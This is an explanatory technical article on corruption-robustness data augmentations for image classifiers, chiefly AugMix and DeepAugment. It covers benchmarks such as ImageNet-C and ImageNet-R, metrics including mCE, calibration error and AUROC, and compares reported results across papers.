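# Corruption-robustness augmentations and their effects on clean accuracy, calibration and anomaly detection

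## How corruption robustness, calibration and anomaly detection are measured

Data augmentation alters training images while keeping their labels, so that a model learns from more varied inputs. It is usually used to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs. Corruption-robustness augmentations help image classifiers keep working on blurred, noisy, foggy or otherwise degraded pictures. The best-known methods, AugMix (2019), DeepAugment (2020) and PixMix (2021), alter images more heavily than ordinary augmentation does and aim for accuracy under kinds of damage that never appeared in training.

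Besides robustness, papers on these methods examine accuracy on unaltered images, how well a model's confidence matches its actual success rate, and the detection of images that belong to none of the training classes. How often these properties improve together is relevant to the AI safety question of whether researchers can improve robustness separately or whether it mostly follows from better models. The answer depends heavily on the measurements, some of which are easy to misread.

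### Classifiers and their training images

An image classifier is a function, usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the confidence. Training adjusts the network's weights on labelled images until the correct class usually gets the highest probability. Researchers then test the network on images left out of training. Normally the training and test images come from the same source, or distribution, so the test score estimates performance on more images of the same kind and gives much less information about other kinds.

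Nearly all image classifiers are trained with some mild augmentation. *PIXMIX* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard recipe as its baseline, in which each ImageNet training image is randomly cropped, resized and randomly flipped left to right. The smaller CIFAR images are padded with zeros, randomly cropped and then flipped. Training a "baseline" or "standard" model in this literature therefore still includes crops and flips.

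Most experiments use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 10 and 100 classes respectively, and each contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which serve as the test set. ImageNet experiments usually use ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers.

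### Test sets for corruption, stability and style

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the test set ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images. A corruption is a change that leaves the object recognizable. The 15 fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
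- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 damaged versions of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C follow the same plan.

Corruptions raised the error of classifiers that were modern in 2019 from 22% on the usual ImageNet test images to 64% on ImageNet-C, according to *AUGMIX* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019). The original benchmark results for ResNet-50 are similar, with 23.9% error on clean images and about 61% on corrupted ones, averaged over all corruptions and severities. These figures are now historical, but *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) reports 38.1% error on ImageNet-C for a much larger network pretrained on Instagram photographs.

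A second benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, ImageNet-P, tests whether predictions stay stable under small changes to an image. It consists of sequences of more than 30 frames, and in most of them each frame differs slightly from the one before. For example, the picture may slide sideways one pixel at a time or gradually brighten. ImageNet-P has ten types of perturbation, and CIFAR has its own -P sets.

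Good results on ImageNet-C could be specific to its 15 corruptions, so researchers later built other tests. ImageNet-C-bar, by Mintun and colleagues, contains ten further corruptions at five severities, chosen to be unlike those of ImageNet-C but about equally hard. A standard ResNet-50 misclassifies 57.7% of its images, compared with 58.1% on ImageNet-C under the same conditions. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions (paintings, toys, sculptures, line drawings and other non-photographic depictions) of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs from those classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

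### Why models should not train on the test corruptions

Training on blurred images is an obvious way to improve accuracy on blurred test images. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) tested this by fine-tuning VGG-16, an older convolutional network trained on sharp photographs, for three passes over ImageNet with different mixtures of blur. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the network's five most probable classes.

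| Images in the extra training | Sharp | Strong defocus | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 90.9% | 61.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Strong defocus only | 16.1% | 88.4% | 60.5% | 28.0% |
| Sharp and four strengths of defocus | 90.6% | 87.0% | 80.8% | 80.7% |
| Sharp and camera shake | 90.6% | 82.4% | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Training on a single strong blur left the model almost unable to recognize sharp images. Adding sharp images back to the training data fixed this, but training on defocus still slightly reduced accuracy on motion blur. Training on camera shake, a varied family of blurs with irregular paths, helped with both of the other blurs (last row). Later papers, including AugMix, cite the study for its failures, but Vasiljevic and colleagues also reported "a fair amount of generalization" between blurs.

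In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort pictures into 16 broad categories, such as dog, car and chair. Networks trained on one distortion beat human observers on that distortion. Yet a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed near chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. Networks trained on eight distortions together handled all eight well, but reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the one type of noise left out of their training. Guessing gives 6.25%, and a network trained specifically on that noise exceeded 70%.

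The AugMix paper describes this pattern as memorization, in which the network fits the specific corruption without gaining general robustness. A high score on a corruption seen in training is therefore poor evidence of robustness to new ones. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and ask researchers who do so to state it clearly. They allow crops, flips and other distortions, and provide four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning a method before the main test.

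AugMix follows the rule by leaving out contrast, color, brightness and sharpness changes, all noise and blur, and Cutout, which masks part of the image. However, banning identical operations does not rule out similar effects. Mintun and colleagues point out that overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something very like motion blur.

### Mean corruption error and flip rate

Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average of error rates gives the hardest ones most of the weight. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this with AlexNet, the first convolutional network to win the ImageNet competition. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

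$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

ImageNet mCE therefore measures a model's error relative to AlexNet's, not the share of images it gets wrong. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but misclassifies about 61% of the corrupted images. On Gaussian noise, its corruption error is 80% and AlexNet's error rate is 88.6%, so ResNet-50 gets about 71% of those images wrong. On brightness changes, it gets only 32% wrong. For CIFAR, papers report the plain average error without dividing by AlexNet's, though some still call it mCE. Even on ImageNet, the baseline mCE of a ResNet-50 varies by up to four points between papers, so it is safest to compare models within the same paper.

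A low mCE can also come simply from a low error everywhere. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing:

$$\text{Relative } CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

ResNet-50 scores 105.0% on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet. It is more accurate than AlexNet on every corruption but loses slightly more accuracy when images are corrupted. The paper concludes that better accuracy explains most of the progress in mCE from AlexNet to ResNet. DenseNet-121, a network with denser connections between its layers, is an exception, with a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4%).

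Stability on the -P sets has its own measure. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is the share of neighboring frames on which the prediction changes:

$$FP^f = \frac{\text{number of neighboring pairs with different predictions}}{m\,(n-1)}$$

The denominator is the total number of neighboring pairs, since each sequence of $n$ frames contains $n-1$ of them. In noise sequences, each later frame is compared with the clean first frame instead. Dividing a classifier's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate, and averaging over the ten perturbations gives the mean flip rate, or mFR. For example, when an object gradually changes size, ResNet-18 changes its prediction between 15.6% of neighboring frames and AlexNet between 23.5%, giving ResNet-18 a flip rate of 66%. Because the formula does not use the true labels, a classifier that answered "dog" to every image would have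 a perfect flip rate, so the measure means little without an accuracy figure.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of all predictions with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. In the notation of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, with true label $Y$, prediction $\hat{Y}$ and confidence $\hat{P}$, perfect calibration means

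$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Few test images share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort the $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_b$ of similar confidence. For each bin they compare the accuracy, $\text{acc}(B_i)$, with the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_i)$. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, and a perfectly calibrated model lies on its diagonal. Two summary numbers are common, the expected calibration error (ECE) and the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

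$$ECE = \sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\bigr|$$

$$RMS = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\bigr)^2}$$

Suppose a model's predictions fall into two bins with equal numbers of predictions. In the first, every prediction has 90% confidence but 80% are right. In the second, confidence and accuracy are both 60%. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. The RMS calibration error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.01, or 7.1%. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, and the RMS error is never below the ECE for the same bins. The AugMix and PixMix papers use the RMS version.

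The Brier score, in the form that the AugMix paper uses, is the squared RMS calibration error plus a "refinement" term, the average of $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy at each confidence level. This term is small when the model's confidence separates predictions that are nearly always right from those that are nearly always wrong. In the example, the refinement is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.20, and the Brier score is 0.005 + 0.20 = 0.205. Nearly all of the score comes from uncertainty about which predictions are right rather than from miscalibration.

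ECE and reliability diagrams remain in use, as the survey of metrics in *VOLTA* (2026) confirms, but the estimates depend on how predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into intervals of equal width, whereas *AugMix* puts 100 predictions into each bin. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues caution in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that ECE estimates can be strongly biased. Small differences in ECE between papers that bin differently deserve little trust.

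A classifier can be accurate without being well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network of 1990s design, with a 110-layer ResNet. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, while LeNet's confidence was about right. They argue that a large network, once it classifies nearly all its training images correctly, can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. A useless classifier can also be almost perfectly calibrated, for example if it guesses at random among ten equally common classes with about 10% confidence each time.

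Calibration can change without any change in accuracy. Temperature scaling, for example, divides a network's raw outputs by a single number before they become probabilities, which raises or lowers its confidence without altering any prediction. Highly accurate models can also be well calibrated, as Minderer and colleagues found for two newer, non-convolutional designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, in a study of 180 models. Calibration still generally worsened on ImageNet-C as severity rose, though more slowly for those two designs.

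### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection, or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, is the task of flagging images that belong to none of the classifier's classes, such as a photograph of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Unlike a foggy photograph of a dog, this image has no correct label. A detector assigns every image an anomaly score $s(x)$, and the simplest score is the classifier's lack of confidence.

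The usual measure is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal image, with ties counting half:

$$AUROC = \mathbb{P}\bigl(s(x_{\text{anomaly}}) > s(x_{\text{normal}})\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{P}\bigl(s(x_{\text{anomaly}}) = s(x_{\text{normal}})\bigr)$$

If two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two normal images score 0.5 and 0.1, the anomaly scores higher in three of the four possible anomaly-normal pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly calibrated model can still be a good detector.

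The result also depends on which anomalies the test contains. In the PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues average their results over seven sources, including random noise, synthetic blobs, close-ups of textures, house numbers and photographs of scenes. An average like this can hide a weak result on any one source.

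## AugMix: mixing simple image operations and rewarding consistent predictions

AugMix trains a classifier on blends of randomly altered copies of each image, and penalizes it when its predictions for the blends differ from its prediction for the original. In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues present the method as a remedy for memorization, because the alterations vary from image to image. It needs no extra data, second network or change to the classifier's architecture. The main gains are on corrupted images, but the paper also reports slightly lower clean error on ImageNet, better calibration and, in a Fourier analysis, less sensitivity to fine-grained noise.

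### How AugMix alters an image

The operations come from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the augmentations that work best on a given task. AugMix excludes those that may overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions, which leaves nine: rotation, horizontal and vertical translation, horizontal and vertical shearing, posterizing, solarizing, autocontrast and equalizing. Posterizing reduces the number of color levels, and solarizing inverts the bright pixels. Autocontrast and equalizing spread an image's tones over a wider range.

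MosaicML's training library has a "safe" setting that excludes the color, contrast, brightness and sharpness operations, whereas torchvision, PyTorch's image library, includes all four by default. Brightness and contrast are ImageNet-C corruptions, so training with torchvision's default exposes a model to similar changes before it is tested on them.

After the usual random crop and flip, AugMix alters an image in three steps:

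1. It builds three chains of one to three randomly chosen operations, and applies each chain separately to the image. The severity of each operation is also random. A rotation might be 2° one time and −15° the next.
2. It draws three weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution, and uses them to average the outputs of the chains pixel by pixel.
3. It draws a number $m$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, and blends the average with the original image.

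The result is

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}})$$

Both distributions have a parameter $\alpha$, which defaults to 1. At this value, every combination of chain weights is equally likely, and so is every value of $m$, so on average the original image gets half the weight and each chain gets a sixth.

Suppose the chain weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $m$ is 0.4. The original image has a weight of 0.4, and multiplying the chain weights by the remaining 0.6 gives 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12. If a pixel has brightness 200 in the original and 100, 180 and 240 in the three chain outputs, its new value is 0.4 × 200 + 0.30 × 100 + 0.18 × 180 + 0.12 × 240, or about 171.

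Longer chains would also add variety, and some earlier methods used them, but each operation acts on the output of the previous one, so the damage builds up. If a translation pushes part of a dog out of the frame, a later rotation cannot bring it back, and no later operation restores the color levels that posterizing removed. After enough steps, the image no longer looks realistic and may not show the object named in its label.

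Mixing avoids most of this because no chain has more than three operations and the original is part of the blend. With $m$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the original has more than a tenth of the weight in 90% of cases. The altered images still vary widely, because nine operations give 819 possible sequences of length one to three, before counting the random severities, and each altered image combines three such sequences in random proportions.

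### The consistency loss

AugMix makes two altered copies of every training image, and the network classifies the original and both copies. If $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predicted class probabilities and $y$ is the correct label, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\, JS(p_{\text{orig}};\, p_1;\, p_2)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. According to *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), AugMix used $\lambda = 12$, and *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) uses the same value in its version of AugMix.

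To compute the divergence, take the average prediction $M = (p_{\text{orig}} + p_1 + p_2)/3$ and measure how far each prediction is from it:

$$JS = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl(KL[p_{\text{orig}} \| M] + KL[p_1 \| M] + KL[p_2 \| M]\bigr), \qquad KL[p \| M] = \sum_{c} p(c) \ln \frac{p(c)}{M(c)}$$

Here $KL$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and the sum runs over the classes $c$.

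For example, take a problem with two classes in which the network predicts (0.9, 0.1) for the original and (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) for the copies. The average is (0.7, 0.3), and the three divergences are

- original: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116
- first copy: 0, since its prediction equals the average
- second copy: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087

Their mean is about 0.068 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. Multiplied by 12, this adds 0.81 to the loss. If the first class is correct, the classification loss on the original is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, so most of the training signal from this image comes from the disagreement.

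Hendrycks and colleagues also explain the Jensen-Shannon divergence in terms of information. If we pick one of the three predictions at random and draw a class from it, the divergence is the average amount of information the class gives about which prediction it came from. If all three predictions are identical, the class gives no such information and the divergence is zero.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence also has an upper bound, whereas a direct Kullback-Leibler divergence between two predictions becomes infinite if one assigns zero probability to a class and the other does not. Because $M$ always includes a third of each prediction, the ratio $p(c)/M(c)$ cannot exceed 3 and the divergence cannot exceed ln 3, about 1.10 nats. The consistency term therefore adds at most about 13 to the loss, even if the alterations make a copy unrecognizable. The AugMix paper gives the logarithm of the number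 of classes as the bound, which is also correct but looser when there are more than three classes. *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Englesson and Azizpour, uses the same family of divergences as a classification loss that tolerates wrong labels.

The consistency term does not depend on the correct label, so three identical wrong predictions incur no penalty. A network that made the same prediction for every image would reduce the term to zero and also get a perfect flip rate, but the classification loss on the original image prevents this.

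AugMix slows training but not the finished classifier. It requires three forward passes through the network for every training image instead of one, a drawback that *Puzzle Mix* (2020) points out, but the measured slowdown is less than threefold. *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports that a ResNet-18 on ImageNet took 2,669 seconds per epoch (one pass over the training data) with standard training and 3,622 seconds with AugMix, an increase of 36%. *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) reports a 20% increase on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Loading and decoding the images probably takes up much of the time in both cases.

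### Robustness on CIFAR and ImageNet

Hendrycks and colleagues trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR and used the same AugMix settings for all four. The table gives the average error on corrupted images.

| Network | CIFAR-10-C, standard | CIFAR-10-C, AugMix | CIFAR-100-C, standard | CIFAR-100-C, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 30.8% | 15.0% | 56.4% | 42.7% |
| DenseNet | 30.7% | 12.7% | 59.3% | 39.6% |
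| Wide ResNet | 26.9% | 11.2% | 53.3% | 35.9% |
| ResNeXt | 27.5% | 10.9% | 53.4% | 34.9% |
| Mean | 29.0% | 12.5% | 55.6% | 38.3% |

AugMix more than halved the mean error on CIFAR-10-C and improved every architecture on both datasets. Mixup, which blends pairs of different training images and their labels, was the best of the other methods on CIFAR-10-C, with a mean error of 23.5%. Cutout and CutMix, which fills the masked region with part of another image, did slightly worse than standard training. AugMix also made predictions more stable, reducing the mean flip probability on CIFAR-10-P from 4.3% to 1.6%.

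The CIFAR results held up well when Wang and colleagues retrained the Wide ResNet. AugMix lowered CIFAR-10-C error from 26.3% to 11.0%, and the AugMix result had a standard deviation of only 0.03 points over three runs with different random seeds.

On ImageNet, the paper compares AugMix with several other methods, all using ResNet-50. The versions of AutoAugment it tests leave out the same operations as AugMix. Random AutoAugment picks its operations at random instead of searching for good ones. Patch Uniform adds noise to a random region of the image, and MaxBlur pooling changes the network to smooth its feature maps when reducing their resolution.

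| Method | mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.6% | 57.2% |
| Random AutoAugment | 76.1% | 52.2% |
| Patch Uniform | 74.3% | 45.3% |
| MaxBlur pooling | 73.4% | 51.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 73.3% | 55.0% |
| AutoAugment | 72.7% | 51.7% |
| AugMix | 68.4% | 37.4% |
| AugMix and Stylized ImageNet | 64.9% | 38.9% |

AugMix lowered the error on all 15 corruptions. Corruption error fell most on contrast (79% to 58%) and motion blur (84% to 66%), and least on brightness (65% to 58%). The gain on contrast may come partly from autocontrast and equalizing, which stayed in the set of operations although contrast itself was excluded. Patch Uniform was more stable than AugMix on sequences with Gaussian noise, with a flip rate of 32% compared with 46%.

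Modas and colleagues report 48.3% accuracy on ImageNet-C for an AugMix ResNet-50 that others had trained, compared with 38.1% for a standard model. This is a clear improvement, but the AugMix model still misclassifies more than half of the corrupted images.

The size of the ImageNet gain also varies considerably between papers. In the newest comparison, *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found less than a third of the original improvement.

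| Results from | Network | mCE, standard | mCE, AugMix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 68.4% | 12.2 |
| Modas and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 65.3% | 11.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 87.5% | 83.1% | 4.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 72.8% | 3.9 |

Training time may explain part of the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues trained AugMix for 180 epochs, while Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained it for 90. The AugMix paper mentions 180 epochs only for AutoAugment and AugMix, so its standard model may have trained for less time. If so, some of the 12.2 points would come from longer training. Yang and colleagues also used standard PyTorch modules, and torchvision's AugMix module alters images but does not supply the consistency loss, so they may have tested AugMix without that loss. Their model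 did improve by a similar amount on the dissimilar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar, from 79.4% to 74.8%.

### What variety, mixing and the loss contribute

To separate the parts of AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues trained the Wide ResNet with different combinations of them.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% | 43.6% |
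| One random chain and consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixing, no consistency loss | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixing and consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Random chains alone account for 9.9 of the 15.7 points gained on CIFAR-10-C. Variety seems to matter more than a careful choice of operations, since AutoAugment's optimized policy only reduced the error to 23.9% with the same network. Mixing removes another 3.9 points without the consistency loss, or 3.5 with it. The loss removes 2.3 points without mixing and 1.9 with it, so the two effects are nearly additive on CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-100-C they reinforce each other, since the loss removes 2.8 points without mixing and 3.9 with it.

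Variety seems to help less on ImageNet, where Random AutoAugment lowered mCE by only 4.5 points and did worse than the optimized AutoAugment policy. This suggests that most of AugMix's 12.2-point gain came from mixing and the consistency loss, although differences in training length could also affect the comparison.

Mixing may help partly because it produces images that resemble the test corruptions. Modas and colleagues made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and compared them with corrupted versions of the same photographs. They measured visual similarity by the distance between the images' internal representations in a separately trained network. On average, a corrupted image was 0.0254 from the unaltered photograph, 0.0206 from the closest version made with AugMix's operations without mixing, and 0.0175 from the closest version made with mixing.

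Hendrycks and colleagues found that combining AugMix with Mixup raised the CIFAR-10-C error from 11.2% to 13.3%. They suspect that the extra blending sometimes makes an image look like a member of another class, a problem known as manifold intrusion. Changing an image's colors can have the same effect, for instance by making one species of bird look like another.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that varying AugMix's settings on ImageNet changed mCE little. Comparing the original image with one altered copy worked less well than comparing it with two, and adding a third helped little.

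Wang and colleagues replaced AugMix's random mixing weights with a search for the weights that give the classifier the highest loss. Their method, AugMax, also changes how the network normalizes its internal signals. On ImageNet it reduced mCE from AugMix's 83.1% to 82.6%, but took about one and a half times as long to train. The gains on CIFAR were larger, up to 3.5 points of accuracy on corrupted images.

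*Puzzle Mix* replaces AugMix's consistency loss with an algorithm that combines pairs of AugMix images. This requires two network evaluations instead of three, and it lowered error by 2.3 points from AugMix's 32.2% on a version of CIFAR-100-C with 19 corruptions.

### Stylized ImageNet and its combination with AugMix

AugMix leaves most of an image's texture in place, whereas Stylized ImageNet replaces it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. They used AdaIN, a fast style-transfer method that adjusts the photograph's internal features to have the same statistics as the painting's. A lemur keeps its outline, but its fur turns into brushstrokes, so texture no longer helps much to identify the animal.

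The idea came from an experiment using images with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a cat covered in elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22% for a standard ResNet-50. Training the ResNet-50 on Stylized ImageNet raised its figure to 81%.

Greater reliance on shape did not by itself improve robustness on ImageNet-C. The network trained only on stylized images had an mCE of 77.3%, slightly worse than the standard network's 76.7%. It did better on noise but much worse on defocus blur and brightness, and it was less accurate on ordinary photographs. Training on stylized and ordinary images together lowered mCE to 69.3%, with gains on every corruption except zoom blur and brightness. When Geirhos and colleagues then trained this network further on ordinary images alone, mCE rose to 73.8%.

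Hendrycks and colleagues used a milder version of the style transfer that keeps more of the original content. Adding it to AugMix lowered the mCE from 68.4% to 64.9%. (The paper's text gives 64.1%, but the 15 individual results in its table average 64.9%.) The combination improved on AugMix for 13 of the 15 corruptions. The exceptions were again zoom blur, where the corruption error rose from 66% to 72%, and brightness, where it rose from 58% to 59%.

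## DeepAugment: distorting images with perturbed neural networks

DeepAugment alters training images by passing them through neural networks whose internals have been deliberately damaged. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, together with ImageNet-R and three other test sets. Like Stylized ImageNet, it changes textures, which AugMix mostly preserves, but it doesn't require paintings. It made ResNet-50 more accurate on synthetic corruptions, real blur and renditions, especially when combined with AugMix. It did not help with storefronts in another country, and it helped only slightly when fashion photographs were taken differently.

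### How DeepAugment alters an image

DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through two existing image-to-image networks while perturbing the networks' weights and activations (the signals passed between layers). CAE is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. EDSR is a super-resolution network, which turns a small image into a larger, sharper one. Without the perturbations, both normally produce an image that looks much like the input.

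The procedure has three steps:

1. Load the network's trained weights and apply a random selection of distortions to them, such as setting weights to zero, negating them or transposing them.
2. Send an image through the network and distort the activations at different layers, for example by negating part of the signal, convolving it with a filter or applying an extra activation function.
3. Save the output under the original image's label.

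The activation distortions change with every image. In the published pseudocode, the weight distortions have a 5% chance of changing with each image, so each set lasts 20 images on average. Hendrycks and colleagues did not choose the distortions carefully or tune them. The resulting changes vary more than those from a rotation or a color change and depend on the image's content, but the object usually stays recognizable.

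Running ImageNet through both networks gives two distorted copies of the dataset. The classifier trains on these and the clean images together, about 3.8 million images in all. Because the copies are made in advance, each photograph has the same two distorted versions in every epoch, whereas AugMix makes new versions each time. Hendrycks and colleagues could not easily make new versions during training because they had to process images one at a time. Running a whole batch through one damaged network would have given every image the same distortion.

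### Noise2Net and the choice of network

A variant called Noise2Net removes this limitation and does not need a trained image-to-image network. It consists of four small convolutional blocks with random weights, applied one after another:

$$x_k = x_{k-1} + \varepsilon\, f_k(x_{k-1}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 4$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, $f_k$ is the random network in block $k$, and $x_4$ is the altered image. The strength $\varepsilon$ is a random number between 0.375 and 0.75. Each block adds its network's scaled output to its input instead of replacing it, which helps to preserve the object. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.6, the first block's network outputs 0.2 at that position, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, then the new value is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. The second block takes the changed image as its input.

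Noise2Net draws new weights for every batch and new filter sizes for every epoch. Its grouped convolutions apply a different random filter to each image in a batch in a single pass, so it can alter images during training without first saving a distorted dataset.

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained classifiers with one source of distorted images at a time.

| Source of distorted images | ImageNet-C, mCE | ImageNet-R, error |
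|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 76.7% | 63.9% |
| EDSR | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| CAE | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| EDSR and CAE (DeepAugment) | 60.4% | 57.8% |
| Noise2Net | – | 57.6% |
| EDSR, CAE and Noise2Net | – | 56.0% |

EDSR helped more with corruptions, and CAE helped more with renditions. They differed most on pixelation, where EDSR reduced the corruption error from 77% to 46% and CAE reduced it to 63%. CAE did not help with JPEG compression (78%, compared with 77% for standard training), even though it is a compression network.

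On ImageNet-R, Noise2Net's random filters worked as well as the two trained networks, CAE and EDSR, combined. The variety of distortions therefore seems to matter more than what the trained networks learned about images. This agrees with the AugMix experiments on CIFAR, in which random chains of operations did better than an optimized policy.

### Results on synthetic corruptions

DeepAugment lowered the error of ResNet-50 on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The table averages the published corruption errors within each group.

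| Corruptions | Standard | AugMix | DeepAugment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 81.7% | 67.0% | 48.7% | 45.0% |
| Blur | 80.5% | 66.5% | 68.3% | 56.3% |
| Weather | 69.0% | 64.0% | 58.3% | 55.3% |
| Digital | 77.5% | 64.3% | 63.0% | 55.8% |
| All (mCE) | 76.7% | 65.3% | 60.4% | 53.6% |

DeepAugment's biggest advantage over AugMix is on noise. AugMix is better on motion blur and zoom blur, and DeepAugment lowers the error on zoom blur only from 80% to 76%. Because their strengths differ, the two methods combine well. AugMix alone lowers mCE by 11.4 points and DeepAugment alone by 16.3, while together they lower it by 23.1. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment reduces the error on every corruption except brightness, where it rises by one point.

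Combining DeepAugment with AugMix also reduced mCE more than pretraining on far more data. ResNeXt-101, a larger network, has an mCE of 66.7% with standard training. Pretraining it on about a billion Instagram photographs reduced this to 51.7%, while DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced it to 44.5% without extra photographs.

Hendrycks and colleagues state that neither DeepAugment nor AugMix uses the ImageNet-C corruptions. However, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested 48 ResNet-50 models in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, and their results show smaller gains on ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions are dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C, including its four extra corruptions, DeepAugment raised accuracy from 41.1% to 54.4%, and combining it with AugMix raised accuracy to 59.5%. On ImageNet-C-bar, DeepAugment raised accuracy from 39.7% to 48.4%, and the combination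 raised it to 51.3%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore carried over to the dissimilar corruptions, as it did for AugMix alone.

### ImageNet-R and the results on renditions

ImageNet is a natural starting point for a test on renditions because its original annotators were told to accept only photographs and reject paintings and drawings. An ImageNet classifier is therefore trained on few renditions, if any.

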